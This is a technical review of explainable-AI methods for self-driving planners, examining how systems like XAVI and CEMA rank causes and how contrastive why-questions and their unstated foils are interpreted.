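*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presented XAVI, an earlier system from the same group for explaining IGP2. Unlike CEMA, XAVI used a causal graph. It turned a completed tree search into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables pointing to it. The other vehicles' goals led to their trajectories, which led to the ego car's macro actions, and those led to the reward components and the final outcome. XAVI estimated the probability of each macro action from how often the search had chosen it.

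To answer "why did you change lanes instead of going straight?", XAVI looked up the likely outcome of going straight and subtracted its expected rewards from those of the actual plan. CEMA's teleological ranking is similar, but compares the action with everything else the car might have done rather than with one named alternative.

XAVI instead ranked the behaviour of other vehicles by how much the probabilities of the ego car's plans would change if that behaviour were certain. It measured this change for each goal and trajectory of a vehicle with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The smallest change came first, on the reasoning that the overall probabilities already reflected the plan the car had chosen. Suppose the ego car changes lanes in 60% of its plans overall, in 90% if vehicle 1 turns right and in 15% if vehicle 1 goes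 straight. The divergences are about 0.45 and 0.77 bits, so XAVI would cite the right turn. If a vehicle had only one predicted goal and trajectory, the divergence was zero and could not show whether that vehicle had affected the ego car. Gyevnar and colleagues thought a more robust test would be to remove each vehicle in turn and plan again, but expected this to take a lot of computation.

The bigger problem was that XAVI could describe causes only as macro actions. In the lane-change scene, its explanation was that going straight would probably have been slower because vehicle 1 changes right and then exits right. In some simulations the two cars started so close together that going straight would have led to a collision, and XAVI gave the same cause for that. Gyevnar and colleagues thought the explanation for the slower arrival should mention that vehicle 1 was slowing down for its turn,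 and the one for the collision should mention its unexpected lane change, but the network had no variable for slowing down.

In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (2024), a summary of his doctoral work, Gyevnar calls XAVI's explanations "too high-level" and mentions several failed attempts to improve on XAVI before he came across Quillien and Lucas's model. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which explanations that mentioned only tactics such as changing lanes had little effect on drivers' trust.

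CEMA can cite braking and relative speed because anything computable from a run can be a feature. It also doesn't depend on tree search, so in principle it could explain any agent with a forward simulator, although the 2024 tests covered only driving. But XAVI had the advantage of taking its numbers from the search that produced the decision. CEMA simulates the situation again afterwards, so its ranking can only be as good as the simulator.

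## How far can the ranking be trusted?

A ranking of causes can be right in the sense that the top causes changed the planner's decision, or in the sense that a person would have cited them. Gyevnar and colleagues concede that they can't formally guarantee correctness, and they doubt that anyone could for human-like causal selection. They rely instead on Quillien and Lucas's experiments as strong evidence that "relevant causes will always be selected". This goes too far, because those experiments tested how people judge simple games. Only tests of CEMA itself can show whether its regression on simulated traffic finds what a planner responded to.

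### Agreement with the planner's designers

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenes from the 2020 IGP2 paper. Two are the lane change and the right turn past a stopped car. In the third, the ego car approaches a roundabout and sees a car there move to the right, which makes sense only if that car is about to leave, so the ego car enters without waiting. In the fourth, a car on the main road stops to leave a gap, and the ego car merges through it.

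Albrecht and colleagues had already described why the ego car acts as it does in each scene. Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA's causes matched these descriptions in all four scenes. The causes also stayed consistent when the question changed from "Why will you change lanes?" to "Why aren't you going straight?"

A mismatch would have counted heavily against CEMA, because the people who designed the planner should know what it responds to. A match is weaker evidence because the comparison is qualitative and covers only four scenes. Gyevnar and Albrecht also worked on both papers, so CEMA's designers knew the expected answers when they chose its features. Two of the scenes, the lane change and the merge, may also be easy, since an early version of ChatGPT identified their causes from a written description after much re-prompting. It failed on the other two.

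A more direct test would be to remove the top-ranked cause and run the planner again. If vehicle 1 never cuts in and the ego car still changes lanes, the ranking is wrong, even if an expert agrees with it. The earlier XAVI paper suggests a similar test.

Gyevnar and colleagues also added irrelevant vehicles to the scenes. The lane-change scene grew to 20 agents and 180 features, and the junction and merging scenes to 16 agents each. The roundabout had room for only four or five. CEMA still found the same causes. This is reassuring, because a regression with 180 features and only 100 runs could fit almost any pattern of lane changes if nothing penalised large weights. But they made sure that the extra cars did not change what the ego car did. The test therefore shows that CEMA can ignore irrelevant vehicles, but not how well it ranks several cars that all affect the ego car's decision.

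### Fewer simulations and worse predictions

Gyevnar and colleagues tested how many simulations CEMA needs by varying the number from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. They drew 50 datasets of each size and averaged the feature weights. The main causes ranked highest even with few simulations, and the confidence intervals were narrow.

Those intervals describe the average of 50 datasets, but a passenger's explanation comes from a single dataset. An average of 50 varies about a seventh as much as a single dataset, so individual rankings could differ much more than the plots suggest. In the worked example, where the ego car changes lanes in 60% of runs, about 9% of datasets with five runs would contain only lane changes or none, leaving CEMA with nothing to compare. The default of 100 runs makes this very unlikely.

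In the other robustness test, Gyevnar and colleagues worsened the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour by raising the smoothing parameter α from 0 to about 32, with 50 runs per dataset. The highest setting turns probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 into roughly 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the simulated driver picks almost at random. The weights fluctuated around the same values throughout. CEMA thus seems to tolerate wrong probabilities, but the test gives little evidence about behaviour that the predictor never lists as an option.

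Part of this stability comes from using logistic regression. Suppose vehicle 1 brakes in 95% of runs instead of 60%, and the ego car responds as before, changing lanes 90% of the time when vehicle 1 brakes and 15% of the time when it doesn't. Ignoring the penalty, the weight on braking is still 3.9, but the correlation between braking and the lane change drops from 0.75 to 0.47. Ranking by correlation would therefore be more sensitive to prediction errors, but it would also be closer to human judgment. People discount causes that are almost always present, such as the oxygen in a forest fire, and a regression weight partly loses this effect.

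### Chance events

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "counterfactual" to mean what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different and every chance event had turned out the same. CEMA instead redraws the chance events after the rollback. If the driver of vehicle 1 happened to brake late because of a distraction, the driver will not brake late in most of the simulations. In a footnote to the 2023 paper on CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues say they use "counterfactual" for any world contrary to fact, not in Pearl's sense.

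In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) use Pearl's three levels to classify the questions robots can answer. Association covers what goes together, intervention covers what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a past case. They put "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the counterfactual level. CEMA answers that question with associations, though among runs that share the same history up to the rollback.

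This matters less for decisions than for outcomes. When the ego car changed lanes, it could not know how later chance events would go, so it had to plan for a range of possibilities much like the ones CEMA simulates. But a passenger who asks "would we have crashed if you had stayed in the lane?" is asking about this drive and this driver's reactions.

The repair is to separate the chance events from everything else. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write each random step as a fixed function of what came before and a noise variable U:

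next state = g(state, actions, U)

They can then change one action and replay the run with the same noise. Nobody observes the noise directly, but *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Rodriguez, 2021) shows how to compute which values are likely, given what happened.

Different functions can fit the same probabilities but imply different counterfactuals. Suppose a driver brakes half the time, whether or not the ego car signals, and U is a coin toss. In one model, the driver brakes on heads in both cases. In another, the driver brakes on heads without a signal and on tails with one. No amount of data on how often drivers brake can distinguish the two models. Yet if a driver braked without a signal, they would also have braked with one under the first model, but not under the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the extra assumption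 that the functions belong to a family called Gumbel-Max models, which rule out one kind of unintuitive answer.

### Effects that look like causes

The second of CEMA's two slices begins when the lane change does, so it can include consequences of the lane change. Relative speed is the clearest example, because it depends on the ego car's own speed. Suppose vehicle 1 slows to 5 metres per second in every run, and the ego car continues at 10 if it changes lanes but has to slow to 5 if it stays behind. "Vehicle 1 is slower than ego" is then true in every run with the lane change and in no other, so the regression gives it a very large weight. "Vehicle 1 is slower than us" may still be a good answer in this scene, but the weight would come from the lane change's effect on the ego car's speed, since vehicle 1 did the same thing every time.

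Other drivers' reactions could cause the same problem. A car in the left lane might brake because the ego car has moved in front of it, and the braking would then correlate with the lane change. The driving version limits this risk by sampling the other cars' trajectories first and choosing the ego car's trajectory based on them. A simulator in which all the cars react to one another would lack this protection.

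CEMA could avoid the problem by ranking only what happened before the action, but it would then lose vehicle 1's braking and right turn, which the planner had predicted and acted on. Making the prediction a feature would be better, because "Vehicle 1 will probably turn right", computed just before the lane change, cannot be an effect of the lane change.

### Features that overlap or are missing

A car that turns right usually also decelerates and becomes slower than the ego car, and CEMA has a separate feature for each. If decelerating and turning right always occurred together, a penalty on squared weights would split the weight of 3.9 between them, leaving about 1.95 for each. An unrelated feature with a weight of 2.5 would then rank first. A penalty on absolute weights could instead arbitrarily give all the weight to one of the two.

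Gyevnar and colleagues refitted the regression on different parts of the data to check how much the weights varied. Neither this check nor their comparison with SHAP rules out that the regression splits weight between features that always occur together. Those features occur together in every part of the data, and SHAP values will show the same split if they are computed from the same regression. A better check would be to drop all of vehicle 1's features at once and measure how much worse the prediction gets. This would also fit Konuk and colleagues' finding that people judge combinations of causes.

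If the feature list omits a cause, the regression may give that cause's weight to a feature correlated with it. In the merging scene, CEMA cites the first car in the queue being stopped. Gyevnar and colleagues mention that a traffic light turning green might get that car moving, but the feature list doesn't include traffic lights. Testing the regression on new runs would help, because poor predictions suggest that something is missing, but the list could be incomplete even if the predictions were good, since the stopped car may predict the merge as well as the light does.

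### Rewards and unlikely events

The order of aims depends on units unless the reward components already include the planner's weights. If they don't, multiplying each component by its weight seems better than dividing each difference in reward by its standard deviation across runs, as in a standardised effect size, because weighting measures how much the component contributed to the choice. Dividing by the standard deviation could rank a tiny but very regular change in sideways acceleration above five saved seconds.

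The designers of the ego car know those weights, but nobody knows them for other drivers. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) argue in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* that the causes of an agent's plans are hard to infer accurately without capturing what matters to the agent, so they learn reward profiles for the vehicles.

Smoothing can also distort the rewards. Suppose IGP2 rules out a manoeuvre in which a car in the left lane would hit the ego car after a lane change. As in the earlier example, the manoeuvre still appears in about 8% of runs. Suppose also that the ego car changes lanes regardless, and that the reward falls by 100 points for a collision and by one point for each second. The lane change then appears to lose 8 points through collisions and gain only 5 by saving time, so collisions top the list because of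 a danger that the planner had ruled out.

The noise test does not address this, because it covered only mechanistic causes. CEMA could weight each run by its original probability when it averages the rewards, so that a manoeuvre with zero probability would not affect the average. It would still need to give unlikely runs full weight when it ranks mechanistic causes.

### Computing actual causes instead

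Other researchers apply a formal definition of causation directly. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) do this for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. They turn the calculation of the agent's policy into a structural causal model, so they can change any reward, probability or part of the state and see whether the agent would have acted differently.

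If the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, the method finds exactly the causes that satisfy the Halpern-Pearl definition, apart from rounding. It ranks them by a score. For each part of a state, the score is roughly the share of alternative values that would change the action, divided by one plus the number of other parts that must change first. In one example, a robot moves left because it is two steps from breaking down (0.85), because of where it is (0.68), and because it is not at a repair site (0.60).

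In another case, the designers gave the robot a small reward for repairs, and only one of the four goal rewards affected its move. The robot was planning to return to a repair site repeatedly to collect the repair reward, so it would never reach some of the goals. The explanation helped reveal a badly chosen reward.

Nashed and colleagues also asked 189 people to rank explanations of three driving clips. People preferred the causal method to an older heuristic when both methods' explanations cited the state, when both cited rewards, and when both cited transition probabilities. But they preferred the heuristic explanation that cited the state to causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities, so the content of an explanation seems to matter as well as the method used to find it.

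The ranking requires a complete model of the decision and a great deal of computation. An exact search has to consider every subset of the candidate causes, and 180 yes-or-no features have about 10⁵⁴ subsets. Nashed and colleagues suggest sampling, limiting how many variables may change at once, or keeping only the most influential variables at each step, but these shortcuts can miss causes.

The Halpern-Pearl definition itself can also give odd results when agents respond to one another. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. The bodyguard chooses the water, an assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed, the victim would have lived had the bodyguard put the antidote in the wine. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, even though the assassin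 would then have poisoned the water instead.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition excludes the bodyguard. It starts from a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the death. An action in that set counts as a cause only if the agent who took it would have had the same information in the imagined version of events. The researchers compared the definitions on the card game Goofspiel. In a version with 12 actions in total, most games had at least 13 actual causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition. The number of causes can exceed the number of actions because a cause can be a set of actions. So even an exact method may leave a long list of causes to choose from.

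*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find actual causes with less computation. More recent work covers a wider range of systems. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines structural causal models with Shapley values, which divide credit for a joint result among those who produced it. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies causal analysis to groups of agents that write code together. CEMA's successor, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), keeps the simulations and adds a language model.

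A system could also combine the two approaches by using CEMA's regression to shortlist five features, then simulating every combination of those features forced on or off, of which there are only 32. This would identify a feature that merely accompanies the real cause, though it would not hold chance events fixed.

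## How does a user's question become a fact and a foil?

Even a correct ranking of causes gives a useless answer if the system has compared the wrong things. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the story to introduce its research on unstated foils.

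CEMA can make the same mistake. Its ranking depends on y, the number that records whether the queried action occurs in each simulated run. If the query specifies the wrong action, or the right action at the wrong time, CEMA will rank the causes of something the passenger did not ask about.

### CEMA's query template

In the CEMA experiments, Gyevnar and colleagues coded every query by hand so that they could concentrate on causal selection. They also assumed that questions are clear about when an action happened, though they admit that real questions are "fuzzy and imprecise". Their finding that CEMA gives consistent causes for "Why will you change lanes?" and "Why aren't you going straight?" therefore does not show whether a program could recognize that the two questions concern the same decision.

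A query has eight fields. "Why did you not turn right?", asked 15 seconds into a drive by a passenger whose car went straight on, could look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Why, what-if or what | Why |
| Vehicle | The ego agent's identifier | 0 |
| Tense | Past, present or future | Past |
| Actions | The manoeuvres or macro actions in question | Turn right |
| Query time | When the user asked | Timestep 300 (20 per second) |
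| Action time | When the action started, for what-questions only | Empty |
| Negated | Whether the question contains a "not" | True |
| Factuals | What the ego agent actually did, if "Actions" did not happen | Go straight |

The passenger gave the foil, turning right, but not the fact, so whoever codes the query has to work out that "going straight" belongs in the last field. An ordinary why-question, such as "Why did you change lanes?", includes the fact but leaves out the foil.

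For an ordinary why-question, CEMA finds the start time u and the end time v of the queried action as follows:

1. It removes the timesteps that do not match the tense. For a question in the past tense, these are the present and the future.
2. It groups consecutive timesteps in which the car was doing the same thing.
3. It discards the groups that do not match the listed actions.
4. If several groups remain, it takes the one closest to the present. The group's first timestep is u and its last is v.

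Suppose the car changed lanes between seconds 10 and 12 and again between seconds 13 and 14, and the passenger asks about "the lane change" at second 15. CEMA will explain the later one. That is a sensible guess, but the answer will be irrelevant if the earlier change was the one that surprised the passenger.

When a question is about the future, such as one about a plan the passenger sees on a screen, CEMA first extends the record of the drive with the most probable continuation.

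### Why, what-if and what

In a why-question, the user asks for the causes of something the ego agent did or will do. In a what-question, such as "What will you do at the roundabout?", the user asks which action the ego agent is carrying out at a given time, so the query must specify the time instead of the action.

In a what-if question, the user imagines another vehicle behaving differently, as in "What if vehicle 1 had stopped?" CEMA describes what the ego agent would have done, then explains why. Because vehicle 1 never stopped in the recorded drive, CEMA samples alternative runs until it has one in which vehicle 1 stops. It then looks for the period when that stop overlaps with what vehicle 1 really did.

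"Why not?" questions are handled the same way, with the ego agent as the vehicle whose behaviour changes. In the example, the car might have gone straight between seconds 10 and 14, while in a sampled run it turns right between seconds 12 and 15. These periods overlap from u = 12 to v = 14, when either action was possible. The negation also flips y, so y is 1 in the runs without a right turn.

If a what-if question contains a "not", as in "What if you hadn't stopped?", the action in the question did happen, so CEMA can find it with the ordinary rules.

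The template has no field for when a foil would have happened. A passenger who asks "why change lanes now rather than in five seconds?" is comparing the same action at two times, but their query would look the same as the one for "why change lanes?"

### Questions that need other calculations

Researchers in automated planning have a finer classification. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. Each form puts a different constraint on the planner, which has to produce a new plan containing the foil:

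| Question about action A | Number asked | What the new plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Why use A rather than not use it? | 75 | Leave A out |
| Why use A here rather than B? | 35 | Use B in that state |
| Why not use A? | 17 | Include A |
| Why is A not before (or after) B? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why use A outside a certain period? | 6 | Allow A only within the period |
| Why use A at this time rather than later (or earlier)? | 6 | Move A by at least a given amount |
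| Why not use A within a certain period? | 2 | Use A within the period |

The passenger's "why now?" is the sixth of these. Questions about timing or order made up 24 of the 168, and a system limited to CEMA's template would misread them.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same approach to systems that combine discrete choices with continuous change. The thesis adds questions about whole plans, such as why a plan takes so long or has so many steps. To answer these, the planner must look for a shorter plan instead of one with a particular action.

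*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) presents the XAI Question Bank, a list of typical user questions compiled from existing explanation methods and interviews with 20 designers of AI products. The list was made with classifiers in mind, but two of its question types would also need new calculations in CEMA. "How to be that" asks for the smallest change that would produce a different result, as when a passenger asks, "What would have made you stay in this lane?" CEMA can test a change that the user proposes, but it would have to search for this one. "How to still be this" asks how much could change without affecting the result, for example how much faster vehicle 1 could have gone before the ego car would have stayed behind it. CEMA's yes-or-no features can't express the answer. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić et al., 2021)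 later built a design method around matching users' questions to explanation techniques.

Why-questions may also be less dominant than the planning study suggests. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people. The most common categories were details of how the robot was doing a task (21.4%), what it could do (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). Self-described novices asked different questions from people with more experience. Krarup and colleagues had expected why-questions to dominate when users already know how the planner represents the world, but most people meeting a household robot would not know this.

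### How people infer an unstated foil

Besch and Gerstenberg wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions, and gave every version three possible foils. One group of participants read a why-question about what had happened, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose what the questioner meant. Three other groups read the same stories and answered different questions:

- what could happen next (prior expectation),
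- which alternative was closest to what happened (closeness), or
- what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

The 200 participants were split about evenly among the four groups.

Hindsight expectation correlated most strongly with the chosen foils (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). Besch and Gerstenberg also found that prior expectation predicted individual choices less well than treating the three options as equally likely.

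They illustrate the difference with a version of the window story in which Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader may expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning. An explainer should therefore estimate the foil after the event, using what the event reveals.

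"What could have happened instead?" is close to asking for the foil directly, which may account for some of the high correlation. The study also had no real questioner, so it measured whether people agree about the foil, not whether they are right. Participants were told to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. A self-driving car can't assume this, because the passenger may be asking because they missed something the car detected.

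Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, sampling 50 answers per story. They then counted how often a model's most frequent choice matched the most popular human choice:

| Model | Matches out of 15 | Difference from human answers (cross-entropy, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2.63 |

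Random guessing would match about 5 times. The last column compares the whole spread of answers, and one half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half. All four models did worse than a program that divided its answers equally among the three options, which would score ln 3, or about 1.10. They must often have given very little weight to interpretations that many people chose. A system therefore could not rely on the spread of such a model's answers to detect ambiguous questions.

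The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, and the newest dates from 2025. Current models might do better. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that, for now, chatbot users may need to state the foil.

### Which foils are possible?

An explainer can avoid guessing the foil if it knows every alternative the agent had. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to list these alternatives for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. The plans form a tree. At some nodes the agent must do everything on the branches below, and at others it chooses one branch.

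Intuitively, a valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done instead of the fact. Checking this directly would mean exploring many possible courses of action, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The fact and the foil must belong to different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option.

In his example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks "why did you get your own card?", the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not valid, because the agent would have had to go there first. Going to Ann's office is valid even though Ann was out, which is useful because a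 user who didn't know that might well wonder why the agent didn't go there.

When the user does not name a foil, Winikoff's method keeps every reason that is relevant to at least one valid foil. This is safe, but the explanation can be long. In the coffee example, it includes all six reasons the agent would give if it ignored contrasts. If the user adds "instead of a colleague's card", only two remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

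The list of valid foils also depends on what the designers put in the tree. If the user expected the agent to make tea but no plan includes tea, the list will not include making tea.

### Settling an ambiguous question

A system can try to infer the foil from context. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) does this for smart homes, where the foil is usually a rule that the user expected to take effect. If a different rule ran, the system scores each candidate on how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that ran, whether the user created it, how often it runs, and how often the system has explained it before. It then picks the candidate whose scores, taken together, are closest to the best available. To see how similarity is measured, suppose one rule turns on a fan when a room is occupied and above 25°C,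 and another turns on the air conditioning under the same conditions if it is also summer. The rules share two of three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 2/3.

If nothing happened, there is no rule to compare with, so the system uses only the other three scores. If an error occurred, it assumes the user expected the last rule that ran before the error.

This approach requires no effort from the user, but a wrong guess produces a fluent answer to a question they did not ask. Herbold and colleagues tested only whether the system works in four scenarios, and did not check its guesses against what users expected. Besch and Gerstenberg's results give some reason to doubt those guesses. The frequency of a rule resembles prior expectation and the similarity of its conditions resembles closeness, which were the two weaker predictors in their results.

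A menu makes the foil explicit. Sarwar's thesis describes a web tool that offers seven types of contrastive question, and Krarup and colleagues built an interface that helps users construct such questions. The user has to know the planner's names for actions and objects and can ask only what the designers foresaw, so menus suit an engineer reviewing a plan better than a passenger in traffic.

Asking the user "rather than what?" works without a menu and lets them name a foil that nobody anticipated. Winikoff also recommends having users state the foil. But asking takes an extra turn, and some users have no definite alternative in mind, as Krarup and colleagues point out. Neither Winikoff nor Besch and Gerstenberg tested whether asking improves the answers.

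Using the action that people would most expect as the foil has better experimental support. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, predicted what a person would probably choose in a task and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, participants who received these explanations became better at deciding on their own than those whose explanations only justified the AI's choice, and were no less accurate when deciding with the AI. However, these participants made the decisions themselves, so the result may not apply to a passenger watching a car. The method also needs a good model of what people expect, and will choose the wrong foil for users who expect something unusual.

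The simplest way to choose a foil is to use a fixed default. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats a question about why a vehicle drove down road A as asking why it did so "instead of taking a different route". CEMA has a similar default, comparing runs with a lane change to all runs without one. If the car stays behind vehicle 1 in 35 of 40 runs without a lane change and turns off the road in the other five, the comparison will mostly be with staying behind. This default reflects what the planner was likely to do, which may differ from what the passenger expected.

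In Winikoff's experiment, the robot's answer may have assumed a different foil from the one most participants had in mind. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive answer was that it had a spatula. This assumed that the user had expected it to toss the pancake. Most participants preferred a longer answer that also mentioned that the first side was ready, perhaps because they were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all.

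An explainer could at least state the foil it has assumed, as in "I used the spatula rather than tossing the pancake because...", so that the user can correct a wrong guess. Two of Winikoff's six scenarios had contrastive answers that named the foil. Participants preferred the full explanation in one and had no significant preference in the other, but the scenarios differed in too many other ways to show whether naming the foil helped.

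## How is a contrastive answer built from ranked causes?

A contrastive answer should cite only what differs between the fact and the foil, such as the number of legs that separates a beetle from a spider. Peter Lipton made this idea a rule, the Difference Condition, which Miller (2018) adapts to AI systems in *Contrastive Explanation*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q, meaning the actual events that ended without Q. In the lane-change scene, vehicle 1's braking caused the lane change, and the corresponding event for going straight, vehicle 1 keeping its speed, never happened.

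David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, which is to cite an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q if Q had occurred. In his example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. Unlike Lipton's rule, which concerns only what actually happened, Lewis's requires us to imagine how the foil would have come about. CEMA is closer to Lewis's rule, since it simulates runs in which the foil happens and examines what led up to it.

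Another philosopher, Temple, objected that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions need no special theory. Lipton replied that Temple's version requires complete explanations of both P and not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. Miller supports Lipton with a case where we know only that the insect in a picture has four wings. We can't list everything that makes it a bee, but we can explain why it is a bee rather than a fly, which has two.

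### Contrast in a structural causal model

Miller builds the Difference Condition into structural causal models, using the Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause. His contrastive cause is a pair, made up of the values that some variables actually had (X = x) and the values that would have gone with the foil (X = y). The pair must meet five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
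2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical version of the situation, X = y is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. No variable has the same value in both halves of the pair.
5. X includes as many variables as the other conditions allow.

The fourth condition is the Difference Condition. To see what it does, take the toy model of the lane change, in which the braking and the free lane were both causes. Suppose the model also distinguishes two things the car might do instead of changing lanes:

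| Vehicle 1 brakes | Left lane is free | What the self-driving car does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Goes straight without slowing |
| Yes | Yes | Changes lanes |
| Yes | No | Slows down behind vehicle 1 |

If the passenger asks "why change lanes rather than go straight?", the only contrastive cause is that vehicle 1 braked instead of not braking. The free lane is not a contrastive cause because, when vehicle 1 doesn't brake, the car goes straight (the foil) whether or not the lane is free.

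If the passenger asks "why change lanes rather than slow down?", the answer is the free lane. Braking is now a cause of both the fact and the foil, with the same value in each, so the fourth condition excludes it. The definition of cause alone did not determine which of the two causes to give.

Miller proves that if we set every variable in a contrastive cause to the value that goes with the foil, the foil happens and the fact does not. In the toy model, the car goes straight if vehicle 1 doesn't brake, and gets stuck behind it if the left lane is occupied. If nothing could have produced the foil, no contrastive cause exists, and Miller thinks the explainer should point out that the foil was impossible. For example, if a passenger asks why the car didn't turn left, the explainer should say that there is no road on the left.

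Miller defines a second kind of contrast, between two events that both happened. A passenger might ask, "Why did you change lanes today but stay behind the slow car yesterday?" Following the philosopher Ylikoski, Miller calls yesterday's event a surrogate, because it stands in for a hypothetical alternative. This definition is simpler because the system can compare two real situations and doesn't have to construct a hypothetical one. If the car in front braked on both days but the left lane was free only today, the system would cite the free lane as the reason for the lane change.

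The two situations can also involve different versions of the system. If an overnight software update changed the rule for overtaking, the difference to cite may be the new rule, even though everything on the road was the same. The two events can also be identical, as when a developer asks why the car still stays in its lane after an update that should have changed this. Van Bouwel and Weber's contrasts between two objects and between two times both compare two situations in this way. CEMA's query template can't express these contrasts because it describes one decision on one drive.

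### What CEMA compares

In CEMA, the question sorts the simulated runs into two groups, and the ranking describes how the groups differ. If the car can only change lanes or go straight, "Why did you change lanes?" sets y to 1 in the runs with a lane change. A query about going straight would set y to 1 in the other runs and reverse the sign of every weight and reward difference. But the "not" in "Why didn't you go straight?" flips y back, so both questions label the runs the same way.

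So when there are only two actions, the arithmetic makes CEMA's answers to such pairs of questions consistent, apart from random variation between simulations, and they would be just as consistent if the causes were wrong.

With three actions, the two questions can have different answers. Suppose CEMA simulates 100 runs with the results below. Vehicle 3 is waiting in a side road, and when the self-driving car stops, it is because vehicle 3 has pulled out and blocked both lanes.

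| Self-driving car | Runs | Average time to goal | Runs where vehicle 1 brakes | Runs where vehicle 3 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lanes | 50 | 12 s | 45 | 45 |
| Goes straight | 40 | 17 s | 8 | 36 |
| Stops | 10 | 40 s | 10 | 0 |

A passenger who asks "why change lanes rather than go straight?" wants to compare the first two rows. A system could also compare the lane change with everything else, or going straight with everything else. The weights in the next table are from separate logistic regressions on each feature, with no penalty for large weights:

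| Comparison | Difference in time | Weight of vehicle 1 braking | Weight of vehicle 3 staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes minus going straight | −5.0 s | 3.6 | 0 |
| Changing lanes minus everything else | −9.6 s | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Everything else minus going straight | −0.3 s | 3.8 | −1.1 |

The second comparison nearly doubles the time saved, because the ten slow runs in which the car stops raise the average for "everything else" to 21.6 seconds. It also gives weight to vehicle 3 staying put, which is a good reason for not stopping but doesn't answer the passenger's question, because it was equally common in the runs where the car changed lanes and those where it went straight. In the third comparison, the same ten runs are grouped with the runs where the car changed lanes, and they almost cancel out the benefit of changing lanes.

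The 2024 paper is inconsistent about which comparison CEMA makes. When Gyevnar and colleagues discuss their results, they contrast runs with the foil and runs with the fact, but their algorithm compares the runs that match the query with all the others. For a "why not" question, the query also lists what the car actually did, but the appendix uses this only to work out when the action took place. The documentation for their published code also has a field for the actual action and doesn't mention using it to choose which runs to compare. If the program follows the algorithm as published, it answers "why did you change lanes?" with the 9.6 seconds and "why didn't you go straight?" with the 0.3, and it uses the 5 for neither question.

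In the third comparison, vehicle 3 staying put has a negative weight, so vehicle 3 pulling out has a positive one. CEMA could therefore cite vehicle 3 pulling out as a reason for not going straight, even if vehicle 3 never moved on the actual drive. This is another problem, because both Lipton and Miller require the cited cause to have happened. CEMA's algorithm filters the features before sorting them, but the published steps don't give the criterion. For past decisions, the filter should at least remove features that were absent from the actual drive.

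### Comparing only the fact and the foil

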